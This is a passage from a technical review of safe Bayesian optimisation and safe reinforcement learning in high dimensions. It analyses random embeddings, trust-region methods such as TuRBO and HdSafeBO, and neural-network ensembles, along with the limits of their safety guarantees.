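But real inputs have limits, and Az often exceeds them. If each input runs from −1 to 1, REMBO clips any coordinate of Az outside that range to the nearest limit. With 20 inputs, the probability that all coordinates stay in range is about 1 in 2,000 for a z of length 1 and 39% for a z of length 0.5.

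REMBO also has to limit z to a search region, which may miss the optimum. If the effective directions are d_e of the original inputs, a region that contains the ball of radius d_e/ε includes an optimum with probability at least 1 − ε. For d_e = 2 and ε = 0.26, the radius is 7.7. Hutter and colleagues searched a much smaller square, from −1.4 to 1.4 along each axis, and 13 of 50 runs (26%) missed the optimum. The theorem's region is therefore much larger than their test needed for the same miss rate. At that rate, four runs with independent matrices would all miss with a probability of about 0.5%.

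REMBO optimised a function of two inputs equally well however many irrelevant inputs the researchers added, up to a billion. It did less well when all inputs mattered. On an image classifier with 14 parameters, standard Bayesian optimisation could beat it.

### Safe trials and the safe optimum

The safety of trials in the subspace doesn't depend on whether the subspace contains a good safe setting. To keep trials safe, the learner can evaluate the kernel on the original inputs after clipping. The restriction argument for lines applies to any subset of the domain, so a valid bound for f remains valid there with the same B. Clipping doesn't invalidate the bound, because the machine runs the clipped x. Hutter and colleagues offer such a kernel as one of two options because it avoids wasting trials on different z that clip to nearly the same x.

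The choice of kernel still matters. The RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains no function that is constant in one of its inputs, so a function with a low effective dimension has infinite norm under that kernel. Its norm under a Matérn kernel is finite if the function is smooth enough.

Finding a good safe setting is less certain. The seed x_s almost never lies in a random subspace through the centre of the box, so a safe learner would use x = x_s + Az. If there is no box, the probability-1 result still holds for this shifted subspace. The safe set in z is then connected in the same way as the safe set in the effective directions, so the U-shaped region that trapped SafeLineBO would not trap this learner. Near the edge of the box, both advantages can be lost, and clipping is more common when the seed is close to a limit.

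The effective directions must include those of both the score and the safety function. If the score depends on three directions and the safety function on four others, m must be at least 7. A safe learner needs fewer trials than REMBO to try several random subspaces, because the subspaces all pass through the seed and a single GP on the original inputs can use every trial.

### How clipping breaks a kernel on z

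The second option in REMBO is a kernel on z, which ignores the clipping. For example, if x₁ = z and x₂ = 2z are each clipped to [−1, 1], x₂ reaches its limit at z = 0.5. Beyond that point, only x₁ increases, until it reaches its own limit at z = 1.

Let f have norm at most B = 3 under a squared exponential kernel with length-scale 1 on x. At z = 0.5, the margin f is 0.15, and it falls by 2 per unit of x₁ and rises by 1 per unit of x₂. These effects cancel while both inputs move, so the margin looks flat, but beyond z = 0.5 it falls at a rate of 2.

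Suppose noise-free trials give the learner the margin's value and slope at z = 0.5, as approached from below, and the next candidate is z = 0.6. Without clipping, the matching length-scale on z would be 1/√5.

| Model | Predicted margin at z = 0.6 | Lower bound with B = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel on z | 0.146 | 0.04 |
| Kernel on the clipped x | 0.149 | −0.12 |

A function that fits this description has a true margin of −0.05 at z = 0.6. The learner with the kernel on z certifies an unsafe setting, even though B is correct for f. Clipping puts a kink in the margin as a function of z, so no B is valid for the kernel on z. More accurate data to the left of the kink would make the GP extrapolate the slope with even less uncertainty.

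Lipschitz-only methods such as LoSBO avoid this problem. Clipping never increases the distance between two points, so a Lipschitz bound that holds for Az still holds after clipping.

### HeSBO, ALEBO and nested subspaces

Later methods avoid clipping. HeSBO randomly assigns each original input to one of the m coordinates and gives it a random sign, so each x_i is z_j or −z_j for some j. Any z in [−1, 1]^m therefore gives an x within its bounds. A kernel on z is valid if its length-scale accounts for several inputs sharing a coordinate. With 20 inputs spread evenly over four coordinates, a step in one coordinate moves five inputs, so the length-scale on z must be 1/√5 of the one on x.

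HeSBO can fail when two important inputs share a coordinate, because the learner then cannot set them separately. If three inputs matter, the probability that each gets its own coordinate is 22% for m = 3, 56% for m = 6 and 72% for m = 10. The subspace must also contain the seed. If the learner shifts the subspace to reach an off-centre seed, some inputs can leave their range again.

ALEBO keeps a general linear embedding but allows only z whose embedded point stays inside the box. This removes the kink, but the remaining region can be small, as the figures for 20 inputs above suggest. ALEBO also fits a matrix of length-scales to the data, so a certificate based on its kernel would depend on length-scales estimated from data inside the safe set.

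Users of REMBO must choose m, but they rarely know d_e. *Bayesian optimization in high dimensions* (Papenmeier, 2025) presents BAxUS, which searches a series of nested subspaces and needs no estimate of d_e. A safe learner could enlarge its subspace in the same way. All earlier certificates would remain valid if the kernel were defined on the original inputs.

Hutter and colleagues tested REMBO on synthetic functions and software settings, where a bad trial only wastes time. SafeLineBO provides direct evidence on random embeddings under hard safety limits, since a random line through a safe point is a shifted embedding of dimension m = 1. HdSafeBO, which the next section covers, relies on an embedding that approximately preserves distances.

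## Trust regions and local models

Unlike a random subspace, a trust region keeps all d directions, but it limits the search to a box around the best point found so far. The box grows while the search makes progress and shrinks when progress stalls. Methods of this kind handle hundreds of inputs, and one of them, HdSafeBO, has a claimed safety guarantee for problems with thousands.

### How the box moves

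*Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) introduced trust region Bayesian optimisation (TuRBO), which has no safety limit.

1. The learner fits a GP to its measurements and centres the box on the best point so far.
2. It makes the box longer along inputs with long length-scales and shorter along the others, while keeping the volume at s^d, where s is the base side length.
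3. It draws one random function from the GP posterior and queries the point in the box where that function is best. This rule is called Thompson sampling.
4. A query that beats the best point counts as a success, and any other query counts as a failure. After a set number of successes in a row the learner doubles s, and after a set number of failures in a row it halves s.
5. If s falls below a minimum, the learner discards the box and starts a new one.

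*Comparison of High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization Algorithms on BBOB* (2023) lists typical TuRBO settings for a domain scaled to the unit cube. The box's side length starts at 0.8, doubles after three successes up to a maximum of 1.6, and has a minimum of about 0.008. A box at the maximum size covers most or all of the cube, and halving its side eight times from there triggers a restart. TuRBO can also run several boxes at once, each with its own GP, and run more trials in the promising ones.

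On a robot-pushing problem with 14 inputs, TuRBO reached a mean reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 trials, whereas an earlier method had reported a median of 8.3 after 30,000. Eriksson and colleagues also tested problems with 60 and 200 inputs. They attribute TuRBO's performance to the local GP, which only has to fit the function inside the trust region, and to the limit on exploration. In a large domain, most points are far from all data, so a global search keeps visiting uncertain regions and neglects the good ones it has found.

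### Constraints without safe trials

*Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Eriksson and Poloczek, 2020) extended TuRBO to problems with constraints. Its algorithm, SCBO, fits one GP to the score and one to each constraint. It draws a random sample of all these functions at a list of candidate points in the box, drops the candidates that break a constraint in the sample, and queries the remaining candidate with the best sampled score. If every candidate breaks a constraint, it queries the one with the smallest total violation. The box surrounds the best feasible point or, if the learner has not found one, the point that violates the constraints least.

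SCBO is designed to end with a good feasible point, and it does not require the trials along the way to be feasible. In the one-gain example, after the first trial at a = 2.0, the GP gives the gain 3.4 a 73% chance of being safe and the gain 4.0 a 58% chance. Each gain passes SCBO's filter in the same share of samples, while SafeOpt rejects both even with β = 2. For noisy problems, Eriksson and Poloczek require a feasibility probability of at least 1 − δ, but only for the point SCBO recommends at the end.

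This freedom lets SCBO solve problems that a safe learner could not start. In one test with ten inputs, only about 1 in 45,000 random points was feasible. The largest test had 124 inputs and 68 constraints. SCBO did better than the other methods on the large problems. Eriksson and Poloczek also prove that it converges to the global optimum as the number of trials tends to infinity.

A safe learner should not copy SCBO's transformation of the constraint data. Before fitting a GP, SCBO replaces each value y with sign(y) ln(1 + |y|), which magnifies differences around zero. The curvature of this transformation jumps at y = 0, which is the safety limit. Because of this jump, no norm bound B is valid under the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5, as with the kinks in the proton accelerator's combined constraint.

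### Following the slope instead of a box

SCBO can get stuck when the best feasible point lies on a constraint boundary. Candidates in the direction of improvement break the constraint, and the feasible candidates bring no improvement, so SCBO counts failures and shrinks the box. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) redesigns the box for such tightly constrained problems. Jing, Fan and colleagues (2026) remove the box in *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization*. To measure the problem, they ran SCBO ten times on a truss design with 25 inputs. Every run restarted at least twice, and the first restart came after a median of 350 of the 1,000 evaluations.

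Their method, LCBO, combines the score f, which it minimises, and the constraint violations c into one function,

Q(x) = f(x) + (ρ/2)·|c(x)|²,

and takes steps downhill on it. In each step, the learner first measures the current point several times, along with other points that the GP expects to reveal most about the slopes there. It then moves once against the estimated slope of Q. The penalty factor ρ grows slowly from step to step, which pushes the search towards the feasible region.

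Jing and colleagues prove a convergence rate that is polynomial in d. It concerns the KKT residual, which measures how far a point is from meeting the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. For squared exponential and Matérn (ν = 2.5) kernels and noisy data, the main term of the bound after n measurements is of order

d^(7/6) · n^(−1/6),

up to logarithms and a factor for the number of constraints. Halving it takes 64 times as much data, whatever d is. In the earlier table for a global search with 40 inputs and a Matérn kernel, halving the error took 262,144 times as much. However, the bound only says that the search approaches a point where the slopes balance, which may be a poor local optimum. The number of measurements needed for a given residual also grows like d⁷, so doubling the number of inputs takes 128 times as many.

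The theorem requires batches that grow with every step. With 100 inputs, the first four steps use 3,010 evaluations and the fifth needs another 2,505. In the experiments, Jing and colleagues used small fixed batches, which the theorem doesn't cover. With these batches, LCBO did better than SCBO and HdSafeBO on random functions with 25, 50 and 100 inputs. On a simulated running robot with 102 parameters, HdSafeBO's median matched LCBO's between 500 and 800 evaluations, but LCBO varied less between runs.

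LCBO has no safety guarantee either. Jing and colleagues say that their setting, unlike safe Bayesian optimisation, permits evaluations in the infeasible region. The method gets past a constraint boundary because it can measure on both sides.

### The safety test in HdSafeBO

Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, designed HdSafeBO for robots and bodies with many muscles. A setting x is safe if g(x) ≥ 0, where g is the unknown safety function. The learner first uses an encoder to translate its data into vectors z with fewer entries, then fits one GP to the score and one to g. It draws a box around the best safe point and keeps the candidates that pass the test

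μ(z) + βσ(z) ≥ 0.

Thompson sampling picks one of these candidates, and a decoder turns it back into a setting the machine can run. An unsafe trial counts as a failure and helps shrink the box. When the box reaches its minimum size, HdSafeBO resets it to the initial size and keeps all the data, whereas TuRBO discards the data from the old box. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) criticises TuRBO for this loss. In safe exploration, the discarded data would also include the evidence for earlier certificates.

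Wei and colleagues promise per-step safety with probability at least α. They assume that g is a random draw from the GP prior. Given the data, (g(x) − μ(x))/σ(x) is then a standard normal variable, and it exceeds β with probability 1 − Φ(β), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If

Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α,

then g(x) ≥ μ(x) + βσ(x) with probability at least α, so a setting that passes the test is safe with at least that probability.

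The sign of β depends on α. For α = 0.9, Φ(β) can be at most 0.1, so β has to be −1.28 or lower. At β = −1.28, the test becomes μ − 1.28σ ≥ 0, an ordinary lower-confidence-bound test. β can be positive only if α is below 0.5, which means the engineer accepts trials that are more likely to be unsafe than safe. Wei and colleagues describe their method as optimistic because they use a positive β. They set β = 2 in all their experiments, and 1 − Φ(2) is 0.023, so their proposition guarantees only that each trial has at least a 2.3% chance of being safe.

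The one-gain example shows how different these tests are. The table lists the gains that each test accepts after the first trial.

| Guarantee | Test | Gains accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, 95%, with norm bound B = 3 | μ − 6.26σ ≥ 0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Per-step, α = 0.99 | μ − 2.33σ ≥ 0 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Per-step, α = 0.9 | μ − 1.28σ ≥ 0 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Per-step, α = 0.023 | μ + 2σ ≥ 0 | 1.0 to 4.0, the whole range |

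The optimistic test accepts any setting about which the GP has no information. After the third trial in that example, the test still accepts a gain of 4.0, although the GP gives it a 10% chance of being safe. Only the size of the box could prevent the learner from trying it.

### From one safe trial to a safe run

Even a strict per-step guarantee allows a high probability of at least one unsafe trial over a long run. If 500 trials are independent and each is safe with probability 0.99, the probability that all are safe is 0.99^500, or 0.7%. At α = 0.9, a run of 500 trials could include 50 unsafe ones on average and still meet the guarantee.

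The argument behind the proposition can also give joint safety. If the prior is correct, the chance that the next trial is unsafe is at most 1 − α given all the data so far, however the learner picked the setting. The chance of at least one unsafe trial in T trials is then at most T(1 − α). A 95% guarantee over 500 trials needs α = 0.9999, which requires β = −3.72. In the one-gain example, the test with this β accepts gains from 1.8 to 2.2, the same range that the valid joint bound accepts.

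The multiplier 3.72 does not depend on the information gain or the dimension d, so it stays the same with 1,000 inputs. The dimension still matters through σ, which returns to its prior value a short distance from the data. Like any guarantee that assumes the function is a random draw from the prior, this one holds on average over functions and depends on the right length-scales. Wei and colleagues refitted the length-scales after every iteration.

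### When the embedding distorts distances

The second proposition in the HdSafeBO paper gives conditions under which a GP on z makes the same predictions as a GP on the real settings decoded from z. The decoder must be isometric, meaning that the distance between any two vectors z equals the distance between their decoded settings. The kernel must depend only on distance, so all inputs need to share one length-scale. The two GPs then have the same kernel matrix.

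The published proof relies on the false step that a setting is at least as likely to be safe as to pass the test. With β = 2, a setting far from all data nearly always passes, but under a zero-mean prior it is safe only half the time. The conclusion still holds because the first proposition applies directly to the decoded settings.

Few decoders meet the condition exactly. A map that preserves all straight-line distances must be linear, apart from a shift, so its image is a flat slice of the domain. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a data set varies most, produces such a slice. But the encoder drops the part of each data point that lies outside the slice, so two distant points can be encoded close together. A neural network decoder with a curved image can preserve distances only approximately, and Wei and colleagues give no bound for that case.

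The one-gain example can show how fast the guarantee weakens. With α = 0.9, the learner accepts settings up to 0.92 length-scales from the first trial. If the embedding understates distances, some of the settings it accepts may be farther away than that.

| Distance understated by | Actual chance that a setting at the edge is safe |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 61% |

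Joint safety falls much more. With β = −3.72, understating the distance by 20% raises the chance that a trial at the edge is unsafe from 0.01% to 0.16%. Over 500 independent trials at the edge, the chance of no violations would fall from 95% to about 45%.

For nerve stimulation experiments, Wei and colleagues trained a neural network with a penalty for distorting distances. Across 10,000 random data points, the correlation between original and embedded distances was 0.97, compared with 0.89 for an ordinary network of the same type. The correlation can be high even if the embedding rescales all distances uniformly, but a fitted length-scale can correct for that. It can also be high when distances between the closest pairs are inaccurate, and a certificate depends most on those pairs. At 0.97, the typical error is still 23% of the spread in distances, which could be as large as the distance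 between two neighbouring settings. Wei and colleagues warn that an imperfect embedding could lead to unsafe behaviour and recommend checking distances before the first trial.

A learner can avoid the problem by evaluating the kernel on the decoded settings, as one version of REMBO does after clipping them. The embedding then only determines where the learner searches. Methods that rely only on a Lipschitz constant L need a limit only on how much the embedding shrinks distances. If every embedded distance is at least 80% of the true one, replacing L with 1.25L restores the certificate.

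### A thousand inputs, a simulated hand and one patient

The first experiment used random functions with 1,000 inputs, of which 40 mattered, and a 50-dimensional PCA subspace. Each run had 500 trials, including 200 initial points. Averaged over 100 runs, 81% of HdSafeBO's samples were safe, compared with 77–78% for the five baselines, among them SCBO and LineBO. It also found better settings, scoring 3.96 to the best baseline's 3.07. SafeOpt never expanded beyond its initial points.

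The baselines were about as safe as random trials would be. The safety threshold was −0.75, so if the functions came from a prior with mean zero and variance one, about 77% of random points were safe. HdSafeBO did slightly better, but 19% of its samples, or about 95 per run, were unsafe.

Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on the total expected violation, the sum of the amounts by which g falls below zero. The bound has the form (1 − α)·√(C·T·β_c·γ_T), where C depends on the noise and β_c on the number of candidates. With 300 nearly independent measurements and 5,000 candidates, it is about 4,000, while the measured violation was 27. The factor 1 − α hardly reduces the bound at α = 0.023.

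In the second experiment, a simulated hand with 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The controller was a matrix of 3,575 parameters that mapped 65 observations to 55 muscle activations. Wei and colleagues used PCA to find five typical patterns of muscle activity, which reduced the controller to 5 × 65 = 325 parameters. PCA patterns are orthogonal, so the reduction preserves distances between these controllers. None of the baselines made progress with all 3,575 parameters. With 325, they were less efficient than HdSafeBO and tried more unsafe settings.

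To find the five patterns, they trained another controller for 150,000 time steps in the simulator with ordinary reinforcement learning, then recorded 1,000 episodes. A learner on a real machine would need a safe source for such data. A trial counted as unsafe if the bottle landed faster than the average landing speed under random settings.

The safety test may have contributed little to these results. Wei and colleagues set β to 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and found similar performance, with safety perhaps slightly worse at higher values. At β = 16, the test rejects almost nothing, and the guaranteed α is practically zero. The box probably accounts for much of the results, because it kept trials near settings that had already proved safe. This agrees with their finding that removing the box made both performance and safety worse.

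The third experiment involved one paraplegic patient with a 16-contact electrode array implanted at the spinal cord. The learner chose which contacts to use and how much current to apply to activate one muscle group without the others. Therapists first ran 132 trials with typical settings, and another 504 followed over a month. Selectivity improved for seven of eight muscles.

The patient and the therapists rated 3 of the 504 settings as unsafe. These caused large leg movements but no pain or physical damage. HdSafeBO had recommended 441 of the settings, including the three unsafe ones, so its failure rate was 0.7%. The proposition guarantees only a 2.3% chance of safety, so something else must explain the low failure rate. The researchers allowed only electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience, and therapists supervised every trial. The study had no comparison group, so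 it cannot show how much the algorithm added to these precautions. Wei and colleagues caution that the method could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

### Does a smaller box narrow the bounds?

Wei and colleagues argue that a trust region also lowers the information gain γ_T, because the learner measures in a smaller space. *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang and Paulson, 2026) shows that this often fails in practice. The typical distance between two random points in a box of side s is s√(d/6), which grows with √d just as it does in the whole cube. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and a length-scale of 0.5, the kernel values at that distance are as follows.

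| Side of the box s | 40 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

Tang and Paulson computed the information gain for the same kernel. With 40 or more inputs and a box side of 0.8 or 0.4, it was close to the value for independent measurements, so the box helps only once it is small. In very small boxes, they found that the GP treats the function as almost flat and may miss local detail.

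They therefore make the length-scale proportional to s√d and prove that the box then has the same information gain as the whole cube does with a length-scale proportional to √d. Their version of TuRBO outperformed the original on test functions with 50 and 100 inputs and on a route-planning problem with 60 inputs.

Scaling the length-scale with the box is unsuitable for a certified learner. Doubling the box doubles the length-scale, but the norm of a single bump becomes infinite once the length-scale grows by a factor of √2. When the box halves, the norm bound B must grow by a factor of 2^(d/2) to stay valid, which is about 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs. A certified learner should therefore fix its length-scales before the first trial and use the box only to limit the search.

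### Joint safety for a local search

TuRBO, SCBO, LCBO and HdSafeBO, as published, have no proof of joint safety. But such a proof is easy to get, because the argument for lines also works for boxes. A learner is jointly safe if it queries only points in the box that pass SafeOpt's test with a valid multiplier. SafeLineBO and LoS-GP-UCB already restrict their searches in a similar way.

The proof of the confidence bound requires the learner to decide whether to use a measurement before seeing its score. A local GP that keeps only the points in the current box violates this requirement, because the box follows the best scores, which overrepresent measurements with favorable noise. Keeping all the data avoids the problem but requires the usual computation for a GP on the full dataset.

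A box also does not extend the certificate. *MF-SCBO* (2026) notes that points in a high-dimensional box tend to lie near its boundary. In a box of side s with d inputs, a random point is typically s√(d/12) from the centre, which is 2.9s with 100 inputs. In the one-gain example, the valid multiplier certified settings up to 0.21 length-scales from a trial, or 0.105 for a length-scale of 0.5. A box with an initial side of 0.8 therefore has to halve five times before one trial at its centre certifies most of the points inside it. Until then, the learner has to draw its candidates close to the centre, for example by changing only a few inputs at a time.

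Local search may settle on a local optimum even when the learner could safely reach a better one. TuRBO and SCBO compensate by restarting in other parts of the domain, but a random restart may be unsafe. HdSafeBO can jump to a separate safe region because its optimistic test accepts unexplored settings, but it loses this ability when β is low enough for joint safety. A safe learner can restart only from a setting it already knows to be safe, so an engineer who wants it to search several distant regions has to supply a safe seed in each.

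## Neural-network ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

Most of the methods so far get their error margins from a GP. Neural networks can learn from millions of measurements and from camera images, but a trained network predicts a single value without an error margin. Training several networks or treating the network's weights as uncertain provides one. Both approaches need much less computation than a GP when there is a lot of data, but neither comes with a proof that the margin contains the true value.

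### How networks express uncertainty and what it costs

An ensemble consists of M networks that learn the same function from the same data but start from different random weights. Often each member also trains on its own random resample of the data. With f₁(x), …, f_M(x) as the members' predictions, the ensemble's mean and variance are

μ(x) = (1/M) Σ f_m(x) and σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ (f_m(x) − μ(x))².

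σ measures how much the ensemble members disagree. In a probabilistic ensemble, each member also predicts the size of the noise, so the learner can distinguish noise in the system from uncertainty caused by too little data.

A Bayesian neural network conditions a prior distribution over its weights on the data, as a GP does with function values. The posterior has no exact formula because the output is not linear in the weights. A common approximation gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of parameters. The learner then draws several sets of weights and uses the spread of their predictions as σ.

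Computation no longer grows as T³ because new data change the values of the weights but not their number. The figures in the table are based on five networks with 45 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 7 outputs, about 400,000 weights in total. Training makes 100 passes through the data for each network, at about six operations per weight for each measurement. The processor again does 10¹¹ operations a second.

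| | GP, T = 25,000 | Ensemble, T = 25,000 | GP, T = 5 million | Ensemble, T = 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting from scratch | 52 s | 60 s | 13 years | 3.3 hours |
| Standard deviation at one input | 6 ms | 8 µs | 4 minutes | 8 µs |
| Memory for the model | 5 GB | 3 MB | 200 TB | 3 MB |

At 25,000 measurements, training the ensemble takes as long as factorising the GP's matrix once, but computing σ is about 800 times faster with the ensemble than with the GP. This speedup matters more than the training time because a planner evaluates σ at every step of every trajectory it simulates.

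### The calibrated-model assumption

Safety theorems for learned dynamics usually assume a calibrated model rather than a specific model class such as networks or GPs. A model is calibrated if the bound |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) holds jointly for all inputs, state variables and episodes with probability at least 1 − δ. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls this assumption very common and notes that without it, a model's uncertainty does not provably guide exploration. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) gives the matching argument for safety. If the model's set of possible next states contains the real next state, and every state in the set is safe, then the real next state is safe.

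A GP satisfies the calibration assumption if the engineer has chosen the right kernel and knows a bound B on the RKHS norm of the dynamics. Papers typically prove their theorem for any calibrated model, show that a GP is calibrated, and then run their largest experiments with an ensemble, which nobody has proved to be calibrated.

The assumption is stronger than it looks because the learner must know β before it acts. If the model's error is bounded and σ never gets close to zero, some β always satisfies the inequality, namely the largest ratio of error to σ. For a GP, β follows from B and the data, but for an ensemble it could be 2 or 200, depending on how closely the members agree where they are all wrong.

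### ActSafe: from Gaussian processes to camera images

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) study a robot that learns in episodes. Each step brings a reward and a cost, and a policy (a rule that picks the next action) is safe if its expected total cost per episode is at most a budget d. Their algorithm, *ActSafe*, keeps a set of policies whose expected cost stays within the budget under every model in the confidence band. It first runs the policy in this set whose trajectories have the largest total σ, which reduces the uncertainty and lets more policies into the set. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to maximising the reward within the set.

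As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs meets the budget. This probability covers all episodes jointly, but the budget limits only each policy's average cost per episode. With a budget of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps, where each collision step costs 1, a policy could collide at every step in one episode out of 40 and still count as safe if it never collided in the other 39.

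The theorem also bounds the number of episodes the learner needs to find a near-optimal policy. This bound grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies it by a million. It also requires the cube of the information gain to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. For a Matérn kernel, this holds only if the input dimension d is below ν. With ν = 2.5, the condition allows at most two inputs, but a pendulum with a motor already has three. The safety part of the theorem does not need this condition.

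As and colleagues tested the GP version on a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes each. ActSafe incurred no cost during exploration, while a version that planned with the GP's mean alone did. These runs also deviate from the theorem, because finding the worst model in the band is intractable. The planner instead simulated a number of trajectories and used the one with the highest cost. It drew the model error independently at each step, whereas the real error is the same whenever the system returns to the same state. Over 100 steps, a constant error adds up to 100 times its size, while independent errors of that size typically add up to 10 times. The simulation can therefore greatly underestimate the worst case.

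For camera images, As and colleagues replaced the GP with an ensemble of recurrent state space models, networks that compress a sequence of images into a short vector and predict how it changes. The policy had 750,000 parameters. The learner added a penalty λ‖σ‖ to the cost of each step instead of searching for the worst model. If the model is calibrated, a large enough λ makes the penalized cost an upper bound on the actual cost, but they treated λ as a setting to tune.

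The learner also began with 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues say it is impractical to ensure safety with randomly initialised networks and no prior knowledge. After this phase, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than the other methods on the Safety-Gym benchmark, in which simulated robots move among obstacles. On three harder versions with sparse rewards, it exceeded the budget once. In a separate test, the learner trained in one simulator and then moved to another with different motor and floor settings. Without the penalty or the optimiser that kept the policy within its constraints, it did not always transfer safely.

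### SOOPER: a safe policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, ActSafe's successor, which replaces the unprotected start with a prior policy that is already safe. The prior policy is cautious and performs poorly, and it can come from recorded data or a simulator. The theorem requires it to meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

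Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the prior policy takes over right after the action. If the sum reaches the budget, the prior policy chooses the action instead. When the learner plans in its own model, each handover ends the episode, and the learner receives the reward the prior policy would still earn. This encourages the learner to find behaviour that is better than the prior policy and never triggers a handover.

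The pessimistic estimate again adds λ‖σ‖ to each step's cost. The theorem gives λ explicitly:

λ = C · (ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (1 + √n_x) β / σ_w.

C is the larger of the maximum cost per step and the prior variance, and ρ is the per-step discount factor on later costs. n_x is the number of state variables, and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, ρ = 0.99, n_x = 7 and β = 5, λ is about 1,800/σ_w. If the budget allows a quarter of the maximum cost at each step, σ has to stay below σ_w/7,200 along the whole path. Averaging n measurements reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so this takes the equivalent of about 50 million measurements near every state the robot visits. Until then, the prior policy would keep controlling the robot, which would hardly explore even though the theorem would hold.

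In the experiments, a probabilistic ensemble supplied σ. SOOPER met its constraints in all five simulated tasks where the real dynamics differed from those the prior policy was trained on. Another test used three stacked images of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, which a pretrained network reduced to a shorter vector for the ensemble. SOOPER also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres, making 60 control decisions a second. Over five runs, it earned about twice the prior policy's reward and met the constraint. Each simulated cost was usually an average over 128 trajectories, so these results, like the theorem, concern expected cost.

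### Constraints on a finite set of sampled models

SBSRL, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drops the penalty and draws M models from the GP, at least one of which should be close to the true dynamics. Each policy's expected cost must meet a slightly tightened budget under every model. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) derived how many samples this requires in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*.

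The proof starts from the probability that a random function drawn from the GP prior stays within ζ of zero everywhere. They write this probability as e^(−φ(ζ)), where φ grows as ζ shrinks. The true function is not zero, and moving the target from zero to a function of norm B lowers the probability by at most a factor e^(−B²/2). With n_x state variables, all of them have to be close at once, so one sampled model is within ζ of the truth with probability at least

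p = exp(−n_x (B²/2 + φ(ζ))).

All M samples miss with probability at most (1 − p)^M. Setting this equal to δ gives M ≈ ln(1/δ)/p.

The table sets φ to zero, which makes the theorem's number as small as possible, and uses B = 3 and δ = 0.05.

| System | State variables | Samples the theorem needs, at least | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 24,000 | 30 GP samples |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 200 million | 30 GP samples |
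| Race car | 7 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 networks |

The real numbers are far larger. With B = 20, the value that Jagdt and colleagues used for their pendulum, the first entry would be about 10¹⁷⁴. The tolerance ζ also has to be tiny, because the tightening of the budget is

ζ √n_x H² C_max/σ_w,

where H is the episode length and C_max the largest cost per step. For a pendulum with H = 100, C_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, keeping the tightening below 10% of the largest possible cost requires ζ below 0.00007. The known bound on φ for a squared exponential kernel is a constant times (ln(1/ζ))^(d+1). With three inputs and a constant of 1, the required number of samples then has more than 7,000 digits.

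The researchers chose 30 samples to match the computation in ActSafe's tests. So few can work if we assume the true dynamics are themselves a random draw from the GP. For a policy chosen without looking at the samples, the true dynamics are then equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 models, so they are worse than all M samples with probability 1/(M + 1). That is 3% for 30 samples and 17% for five. A planner does look at the samples and will favour policies that happen to do well on them, so the actual risk is higher. Prajapat and colleagues don't make this assumption. They need so many samples because their method has to work for any fixed function within the norm bound.

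On the pendulum and the cart-pole, SBSRL stayed within its budget with two of the three ways of drawing samples, each tested over five runs. One was the version the theorem covers, which keeps the same samples from the prior throughout learning. The other, used in the main experiments, draws samples independently at each step, as in ActSafe. The third draws new functions from the updated GP in every episode, and it led to a small violation on the cart-pole. The violation's mean and standard deviation across runs match a single run exceeding the budget of 1.5 by about 0.13.

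The network version of SBSRL enforces the constraint separately on each of five ensemble members. The researchers state that it is an empirical heuristic to which the GP theorems do not apply. It was tested on a race car with a seven-dimensional state and two controls, and the model's input covered five time steps, or 45 numbers. The learner started from 25,000 recorded transitions, about seven minutes of driving under a safe but slow policy, and then trained for 75 episodes. The cost budget allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL stayed within it in all three runs, while a version that enforced the constraint only on the average prediction had higher costs. SBSRL also stayed within its budget in five simulated tasks with 25 runs each, including on a humanoid and a quadruped.

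### When the members agree and are wrong

A GP's kernel restores its uncertainty away from the data, but an ensemble has no equivalent mechanism. Networks with the common rectified linear units are piecewise linear, so each member continues as a straight line far enough from the data. Members that fitted the same data tend to continue in the same direction.

Suppose a learner has measured a safety margin at 100 evenly spaced settings in an interval of width 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Near the edge of the interval, each ensemble member has fitted a straight line to its own resample of the data. One unit past the edge, the standard error of such a line is 0.05, whereas a GP with length-scale 0.5 would have a standard deviation close to 1. If the true margin drops 1.5 below the line, the ensemble needs a β of 28 to cover it. With 10,000 measurements in the same interval, the members'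 spread is ten times smaller, so β must be 280. More data inside the safe set make the ensemble more confident outside it, although they contain no information about that region. Different starting weights add some disagreement, but no theorem relates its size to the distance from the data.

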